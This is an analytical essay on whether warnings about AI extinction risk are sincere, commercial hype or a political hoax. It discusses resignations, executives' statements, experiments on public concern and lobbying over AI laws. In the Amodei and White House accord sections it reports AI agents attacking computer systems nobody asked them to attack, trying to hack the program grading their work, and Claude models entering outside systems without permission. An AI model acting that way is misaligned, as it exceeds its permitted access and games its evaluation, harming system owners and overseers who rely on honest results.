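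In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That June he said in public that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. By November 2023, when OpenAI was famous and raising billions, he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct. That was an odd time to drop the fear if he had adopted it to sell AI. Still, this history only rules out the claim that the companies invented the danger. They may have kept repeating an old idea because it was useful, and Altman's changes of tone make his statements weak evidence either way.

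Academics are better witnesses on this point. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023, mainly so that he could criticize the company freely, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, stayed in academia and became one of the best-known people to warn of extinction. Neither needs to persuade investors that a product is powerful. Vinsel would reply that professors also benefit from alarm, through grants and attention, and he'd be right about some of them. But Hinton and Bengio were already famous, and they were warning about their own life's work. They could still be mistaken. Samrat X and Sharma report that Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10 per cent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction, but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

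### The companies that kept quiet

Defenders also ask why so many of the people selling AI have tried to reassure the public if fear sells it. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta, was asked whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he chose "more hysterical". Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, compared the technology to a microwave oven. In private, Zuckerberg also seems to have thought that talk of danger was bad for business. Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

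Musk's xAI should never have been on the usual list of silent AI laboratories, which also includes Meta, the French start-up Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Musk has warned about AI for over a decade and has put the risk as high as 20 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Meta is now a doubtful case. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI research done by AI could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing such research. The signatories included Meta's director of alignment and risk and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, who wrote of "unprecedented social and safety risks". They were speaking for themselves, and the statement doesn't mention extinction.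 But Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, used to mock people who worried about losing control of AI, and his successors have signed a statement that it is a real risk.

Neither Mistral nor DeepSeek appears among the employers of the first twenty signatories on the statement's website, though French and Chinese researchers had little reason to sign a request to the US government.

Companies can also have selfish reasons not to warn. A company that lets anyone download its models has good reason to call them safe, because a frightened government might ban their release. One that funds its AI from advertising revenue doesn't need to excite outside investors. Critics can therefore say that fear helps some AI businesses and harms others. This is plausible, but it weakens the accusation, because if a company's warnings and its rivals' reassurances both count as marketing, listeners can't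 learn much about AI from either.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Several employees have given up jobs or money over these fears. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose millions of dollars' worth of OpenAI shares so that he could criticize the company. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, so he gave up less than he would have by leaving the industry.

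On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned after about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

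Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called both companies' safety work too weak to withstand the pressure on the people doing it, rather than fake. He said these people see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

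The next day he told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). He had worked there for only four months, and employees receive their first shares after six. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could in principle profit if his warning made all AI companies look more valuable. But he had just accused OpenAI of recklessness in front of 100 million people, and he had written that fixing the problem might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. It therefore seems unlikely that he was trying to raise the price of his shares.

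Critics saw signs of planning in the timing. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post by a pseudonymous programmer, attributes this to an ordinary press embargo, which is probably right. Coxon evidently wanted publicity for the warning, but that is different from wanting to sell something.

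Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of current AI, defended Coxon's character but rejected his forecast. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) complained that people were lying about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to report what people at the two companies believed, but that some of Coxon's other statements were speculation or outside his expertise. This seems right, because Coxon has direct knowledge of his colleagues' fears but much less of whether those fears will come true. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared what the pressure would do later.

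### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. On 9 September he replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

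Axios reported that many people took this for either a public relations disaster or calculated fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. A public relations disaster seems likelier. A warning about a powerful technology might attract investors, but a senior employee's admission that the company doesn't know how to control it is hard to use in a sales pitch. Hubinger's statement does resemble the guardian story in that it paired the danger with an assurance that his employer was doing its best.

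Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent was a personal judgement, and he cited no data from which anyone could calculate it. Although most people outside AI laboratories would refuse to board an aircraft with a one in ten chance of crashing, Axios explains that inside the laboratories such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented.

The agreement between Coxon and Hubinger is also weaker evidence than it might seem. They worked at the same company and had presumably heard many of the same arguments. If AI companies attract people who already expect AGI to be near and dangerous, agreement among their employees partly reflects whom they hire. Paddo thinks the replies from Hubinger and other colleagues explain why Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for Leike's. Those colleagues confirmed that the fear was common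 inside the companies, but they couldn't confirm in the same way that it was justified.

### The calls to slow down

In January Dario Amodei criticized the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for exaggerated language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", although he also thought that real danger was much closer than it had been in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 12 September he called for AI companies to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they were making their models more capable too quickly for safety work to keep up (Amodei, 2026).

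Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over huge numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is his own. Amodei was about to take his company public, but readers don't have to rely on his word about the incident, because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had investigated it.

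He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress. They would need government help to do this, because some cooperation between competitors raises legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

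Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Altman wrote that he also thought "we need to pace the frontier", Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement among the main AI companies, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Some senators asked for briefings, while the Trump administration's side treated the alarm as a political hoax.

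Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, the outside evaluators. That is some evidence of sincerity, because a company gives something up when it lets outsiders watch its work and report on it, and people can see whether it does so. The other two steps require nothing of Anthropic until somebody else acts. Amodei also wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and that a coordinated slowdown would spare companies from "sacrificing commercial advantage". Paddo observes that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but proposed something much milder than the ban Coxon had suggested. A cynic could say that Amodei found a way to look responsible while keeping his lead, and a sympathetic reader could say that a company acting alone can't do much more. Because the essay fits both readings, it is weaker evidence of sincerity than a resignation.

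### Sincere warnings can still sell

The hype critics can accept nearly all of this. Coxon gave up money, Hubinger embarrassed his employer, and Turing had nothing to sell. This is strong evidence that those three, at least, did not give their warnings to promote AI, but it does not refute the claim that such warnings promote AI anyway.

Sincerity may even make the warnings work better as advertisements. Coxon wrote that the companies would soon have "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight". An investor would have discounted that claim from an Anthropic salesman. But Coxon had just given up his shares, which is the defenders' best evidence that the warnings are honest. His claim therefore deserves more belief, and so it could do more for the valuation.

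But this would be hype only if Coxon had exaggerated what the technology can do. We don't usually blame a geologist for an oil company's share price when the oil he reported is there. Investors would also have learned from Coxon's warning that the product might be banned or might kill them, which should have made some of them hesitate.

### The distraction argument

Investment is only one of the effects the critics have in mind. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and *Big bang, low bar* quotes it as an example of the wish to put extinction aside. *Examining Popular Arguments* turns this complaint into a formal argument. One of the philosophers who wrote it works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the March 2023 pause letter, so he has an interest in the answer. By the rule above, that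 is a reason to check their reasoning rather than ignore it.

The first premise of their version asserts that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their proposals for new laws on AI that doesn't exist yet.

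The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion that it does distract them follows from the two premises.

The philosophers accept that investment grew. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that extinction warnings caused the increase. They think ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They add that the extra money could also pay for work on present problems.

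They also accept that executives have been prominent, but executives already had money and connections, and executives in other industries have dominated policy debates while playing risks down. Many signatories of the May 2023 extinction statement were academics or came from charities and other groups that don't share the executives' interests. The paper accepts that executives who fend off regulation can distract from current harms, but it attributes this to ordinary commercial behaviour and argues that fear of extinction strengthens the case for regulating AI now.

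On the third effect, the paper gives examples of companies behaving differently. When Gemini produced historically inaccurate images of people in early 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "unacceptable" and withdrew the feature rather than changing the subject to superintelligence. That July, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting the authorities to risks. A company that wanted to exploit talk of danger would hardly need to suppress it, although it might want to choose which dangers people talked about.

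For the fourth effect, the philosophers cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, then vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also point out that President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan cites the same order for the opposite conclusion. The two sides disagree about how much weight to give a topic that a law mentions but does little about.

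On the second premise, the paper argues that more attention to one danger doesn't always mean less for another. It cites an earlier review that found Google searches about AI ethics had grown or held steady as fear of extinction spread, and that organisations working on current harms had kept their funding. The philosophers concede some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might spend the available money on cleaning up training data, which someone worried about superintelligence might think useless.

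Their rebuttals weaken this version of the argument more than they weaken the complaint behind it. The first premise asserts all four effects, so it fails if any one of them does, but a critic could drop the weakest and keep the rest. The rebuttals also rely mostly on examples, as Bender and Hanna do. Newsom's veto shows that one governor put catastrophic risk second on one occasion. Finding out whether extinction stories usually make people care less about present harms required showing the stories to many people and asking them about those harms.

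### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, did that in 2024. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which included 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi published their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

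In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great the impact would be.

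The extinction headlines modestly increased fear of extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A ten-point version of the question in the third experiment showed a rise of 0.31, but that result was not significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. These findings give the hype critics a little support, since reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing it, but they don't show that people thought AI more useful.

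The test of distraction is what happened to concern about immediate harms:

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
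| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers conventionally call a value below 0.05 statistically significant. Only the first row is clearly below that threshold, and there the extinction headlines made people slightly more concerned about immediate harms.

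The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only result that favours the critics, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check earlier results, and this one didn't hold up. Their figures for the third experiment imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely among the people they tested. But the second experiment differed in ways that might matter, since half its participants were British and each participant rated only one statement of each kind instead of all of them. The paper's title is therefore a little too confident. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. They also found that people in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones,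 and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence against the idea that a reader who worries about extinction stops worrying about biased software. But the participants answered straight after reading five headlines, and years of such coverage might affect them differently. They could also rate every danger at ten out of ten, whereas Calo's complaint was about finite money and attention. A parliamentary committee with time for six hearings has to choose which dangers to examine, and a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose how much to spend on each.

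In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction. They accept that the experiments are evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but regard the effects on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. They discuss the result alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented social and environmental harms. Lawmakers might neglect those harms even if voters still cared about them just as much, especially if all the experts advising them came from the companies.

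To test that, researchers would have to count hearings, grants and regulators' staff before and after the 2023 extinction warnings. They would still have trouble separating the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which had made both kinds of danger more visible a few months earlier.

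## The case that the alarm is a political hoax or a bid for favourable rules

Donald Trump's administration also thinks somebody manufactured the alarm about AI, but it has different suspects. In September 2026 the president called the fear of extinction a hoax. His vice-president, JD Vance, suspected a trick by the AI companies, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, blamed a well-funded network of campaigners.

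Some people in the technology industry hold milder versions of this view, though they disagree about AI itself. Yann LeCun thinks today's language models are overrated and heading for a dead end. While still at Meta, he called Dario Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about AGI while building it, according to The Decoder. Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced in September that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Shultz (2026) notes in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down* that Huang had said so before. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start Google's deep-learning research, accepts that AI has harmful uses but thinks the talk of extinction is based more on science fiction than on science.

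### How costly rules can help the companies that ask for them

The best argument that the alarm is a bid for favourable rules is that established companies can gain from rules that cost them money. Suppose a new law requires each AI company to spend $20 million a year on audits. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of it on audits, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. If the law drives out enough start-ups, the large company may gain more in sales than it spends on audits.

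Some rules would be harder still on open models, which anyone can download, alter and run. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but the developer of an open model can't do either once people have copies. A law that made every developer monitor its users would inconvenience OpenAI but nearly ban open models, which compete with OpenAI's products and are often free.

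Ng made this argument in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter to readers of his newsletter, The Batch. He wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to put heavy burdens on competitors, including the developers of open models. He argued that alarm also attracts attention, lets a company or a legislator play the saviour, and creates customers for businesses that help others comply with new laws. He also described how people might become more alarmist without planning to. Someone makes a mild statement about danger, receives praise, makes a stronger one, and then feels bound to stay consistent.

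In November 2025 LeCun told Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator worried about AI-assisted hacking, that people were scaring everyone "so that open source models are regulated out of existence".

The argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic illustration in 1983. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained from the same laws because they had no legal competition on those days. A sincere campaigner and a calculating company can similarly want the same AI law. So the argument can't show that the danger is a hoax, but it does give people a reason to check whom each proposed law would burden, whatever they think about the risk of extinction.

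Ng writes that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about what a policy would do. He also declares his own interest, as someone "strongly pro open source". Others on his side have more money at stake. Nvidia benefits from having as many AI developers as possible to buy its chips, and Shultz reports that the company had just bought Hugging Face, the best-known host of open models, for $12.9 billion.

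### From "psyop" to "hoax"

In October 2025, well before the latest alarm, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he thought would damage start-ups. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he has also described a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a well-funded network that includes former Biden officials.

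In the second week of September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Sacks and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast suggested that the outcry was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the coming midterm elections and growing competition from open models. Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

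Wealthy donors have funded AI safety research and campaigning for years, and Coxon arranged for a newspaper interview to appear with his announcement. But most campaigns have donors and plan their publicity, including campaigns about real dangers. The outcry would be a psyop only if somebody were directing people to spread fears that they knew to be false or didn't care about. It would also be a strange way to help the large AI companies, since it began when a former employee told the public that two of them were gambling with people's lives.

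Sacks had a better reply to Amodei, who called on 12 September for AI companies to slow down. He asked why they needed the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He also told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Any company can slow its own work, but Amodei wanted the leading companies to slow down together, which competition law may prevent without the government's help.

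On 14 September, Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many leading AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", which seemed to him "a bit of a trojan horse" (clip posted by the journalist Aaron Rupar, 2026). A Korean newspaper report, 헤럴드경제 미주판's *미 밴스 부통령 “AI 업계의 규제강화 요구, 트로이 목마 같아”* (2026), took this as a criticism of existing companies that profit when new rules make it harder to enter the market. Vance still wanted Congress and the White House to agree on some rules that would address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026).

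RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) describes six less measured posts that Trump published the same day on his social network, Truth Social. He called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax, "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia or what he calls the global warming scam. He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel", and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president. He then telephoned Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at a conference run by the *All-In* hosts, and told the audience over a speaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

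In one post, Trump reasonably asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, backed the president, as Vance did. But Trump's question is hard to reconcile with Vance's suspicion, because rules that would bankrupt the AI companies would be useless to them as a Trojan horse. If the companies really are asking for such rules, the simplest explanation is that they are frightened.

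Trump did add the condition "if strongly implemented", and the companies may be counting on weak rules. The tobacco company Philip Morris set a precedent in 2009, when it supported a law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration the power to regulate cigarettes. Its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would make it harder to compete with Marlboro, the best-selling brand. A company can therefore admit that its product is deadly, ask for regulation and expect to gain from the rules.

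### The renaming of AI and the White House accord

On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US government documents would now call AI "super intelligence". He said the word "artificial" made it "sound fake and it is not fake". He promised not to stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution", and compared people who warned about AI to those who had warned about global warming. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, points out that "super intelligence" already had a meaning, and that nobody could tell whether Trump intended that meaning. Merchant guesses that he meant "super" as in Superman.

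Trump signed an executive order on the new name a week later. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the only consultation the order cites is a poll of his Truth Social followers, in which 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". The order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to existing rules, contracts and grants. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

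Until Congress adopts a definition of super intelligence, the term means whatever US law already defines as AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. A program that estimates house prices therefore counts as super intelligence in a federal report. Readers of official documents will now have to work out whether the writer means this or the much narrower sense that researchers use.

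On the same day, 29 September, Trump gathered AI executives at the White House to sign an accord on safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train or release the most advanced models:

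- Controls on what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training and after release, including checks for biological, chemical and hacking risks.
- An internal team that tests whether those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator who tests them independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and said the companies should police themselves. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei also signed, but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

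The accord is hard to reconcile with the posts of two weeks earlier. It includes a request that companies monitor whether their models are aligned and make sure the models don't break into other people's computer systems. Mascellino connects that request with four cases Anthropic had disclosed, in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission, and with incidents OpenAI and Meta had reported. The administration had treated advanced AI as dangerous before. In June, Trump had signed an order encouraging developers to let the government and some operators of critical infrastructure use advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The same month, his administration restricted Anthropic's models on national security grounds.

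Trump appears to accept that AI can help people hack but to deny that it could take over. Many people hold both views, and they don't contradict each other. But that position is much weaker than calling the whole alarm a hoax, and Amodei cited the incidents that led to the accord as part of his evidence for wanting to slow down.

### Two opposite complaints about the same warnings

The hype critics and the administration both say that powerful people are exploiting fear of AI. They agree on little else.

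| | Hype critics | Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| Who profits from the alarm | AI companies and their investors | Large AI companies, Democrats and safety campaigners |
| What is false | That AI is, or will soon be, powerful enough to end humanity | That AI will escape control and end humanity |
| What the alarm does to the AI boom | Feeds it | Threatens it |
| What should follow | Enforceable rules on the harms AI causes now | Faster construction, with companies policing themselves |

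Extinction warnings should attract investors if the critics are right and scare them away if the administration is right. AFP's report of Trump's posts mentioned that the alarm had sent stocks falling, which favours the administration, though one bad day on the stock market is weak evidence of what private investors will pay for a share of Anthropic. Both sides could be partly right, since a warning might make one company look valuable and still lead to rules that hurt the whole industry.

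The second row of the table matters most for the advertising objection. The critics doubt the danger because they doubt AI's power, while Trump doubts only the danger. He told the United Nations that AI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, then ordered his government to call it super intelligence. He has also called AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history. These claims help to sell AI. If extinction warnings are hype because they exaggerate what AI can do, then so are these claims, and they come without a warning that might put buyers off.

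Huang's announcement that AGI has arrived raises the same problem. He has dismissed the alarm by comparing AI to a microwave oven, but his company's sales depend on other companies continuing to build data centres for something much more powerful. LeCun is more consistent, because he thinks the machines are overrated both as products and as threats. An official can't avoid promoting the industry just by denying that AI is dangerous, and would also have to be as cautious about its promises as LeCun is.

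### Which companies backed which laws

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are meant to govern. If the companies had raised the alarm to bring this about, the ones that warn about extinction should have spent 2025 and 2026 campaigning for strict laws, especially laws that small companies and open models couldn't meet, but most of them didn't.

The pattern began with SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Meta opposed it, and so did OpenAI and Google, although Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had both signed the extinction statement the year before. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it. Ng opposed it and complained in his letter that a prominent backer had a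 conflict of interest through a business that might profit from the bill.

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration for a federal policy that would override state AI laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, supported the idea. Amodei called a ten-year ban "far too blunt" in the New York Times and asked Congress to make AI companies publish how they test for serious risks. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

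California then passed a milder law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying if they had already accepted similar European rules or made a safety agreement with the federal government. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, after the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it. That month Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

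Anthropic is therefore the only leading company that fits Sacks's accusation at all well, but the details of SB 53 weaken the accusation. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models also take an enormous amount of computing to train, so a start-up with a few dozen employees has almost nothing to do. Amodei made this point in his reply to Sacks in October 2025, and added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The law also doesn't forbid anyone to release an open model.

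A more careful version of the accusation holds up. SB 53 required little extra work from Anthropic, which already published the kind of safety plan the law requires, and more from large competitors that had done less. Anthropic has also campaigned for strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, where many of the best open models come from, while Nvidia has fought such limits. Anthropic gives national security as its reason, and many people with no commercial interest agree. Still, if the limits work, they will slow down some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, which fits Yandle's account of rules supported both by people with moral reasons and by businesses that profit from them.

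### Where the political money went

Political donations are a useful test because they cost more than statements do. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. The committee supports a single national AI policy in place of state laws, and an allied group announced a $10 million advertising campaign to promote one.

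The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In advertisements that said little about AI, it attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts for immigration enforcement. That job would bother Democratic voters in Manhattan more than his views on safety plans. Meta set up its own committees to support state politicians friendly to the industry, and had committed about $65 million to them by February 2026.

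Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million that February to Public First Action. The group supports candidates from both parties who want safeguards on AI, and it opposes overriding state laws without a strong national standard. By then, Leading the Future and Meta had raised or committed more than nine times as much. Brockman gave his money personally, and not everyone at OpenAI shares his views. But on these figures, most of the industry's political money went towards preventing binding rules rather than obtaining them.

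That is poor evidence for a plot to frighten the government into regulating. It fits a more familiar kind of influence, in which companies try to keep the rules weak. Several hype critics, including Calo, suspected this from the start.

The White House accord deserves the same scrutiny, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, and the text suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. No start-up, university or consumer group signed it. Vance was worried that the largest AI companies would write the rules for everyone else, and two weeks later Trump invited six of those companies to start doing so.

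## Does talk of danger raise money?

The hype critics think fear of AI brings money into the industry, and the Trump administration thinks it drives money away. People on both sides often cite evidence that doesn't address this question. For example, investors have put enormous sums into companies that promise AGI, but this shows only that the promise attracts money. To show that warnings of danger help raise money, critics would need evidence that companies raise more with them than they would have by promising new medicines and cheaper office work.

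Promise and danger are hard to separate because one sentence can convey both. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's dangers, Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not be mature enough to use it. A citizen might take this as a reason to slow down, and an investor might take it as a sign that Anthropic will soon have unimaginable power to sell. Other warnings contain much less promise because they describe a product that doesn't follow instructions, as when Amodei wrote in September about AI agents attacking computers without being asked to.

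### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is worth $0.2 trillion as an ordinary business and $5 trillion if its AI transforms the economy. Investors who give the transformation a 5 per cent chance would value the company at 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 5, or $0.44 trillion. Then a well-known researcher warns that the company's AI could soon overpower humanity. The investors aren't sure about the threat, but they decide that the AI must be better than they had thought, and they raise their estimate of the chance of transformation to 10 per cent. They now value the company at 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5, or $0.68 trillion. The warning has added $240 billion to the company's value without any change in the product.

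But investors may also expect governments to regulate a frightening technology strictly. If they think the rules would cut the $5 trillion by 48 per cent, to $2.6 trillion, the whole gain disappears. A warning could even lower the price if it made investors expect those rules without making them think better of the technology.

| What the warning does to investors' beliefs | Chance of transformation | Company's value if it happens | Company's value today |
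|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | $5 trillion | $0.44 trillion |
| Makes transformation seem likelier | 10% | $5 trillion | $0.68 trillion |
| Makes transformation seem likelier and strict rules certain | 10% | $2.6 trillion | $0.44 trillion |
| Makes only strict rules seem certain | 5% | $2.6 trillion | $0.32 trillion |

The effect also depends on what investors already believed. If they gave transformation a 50 per cent chance and the warning raised it to 55 per cent, the company would again gain $240 billion, but from a starting value of $2.6 trillion. Its price would rise by 9 per cent, compared with 55 per cent in the first case. Warnings should therefore produce the largest percentage rise for a company whose investors still doubt the technology.

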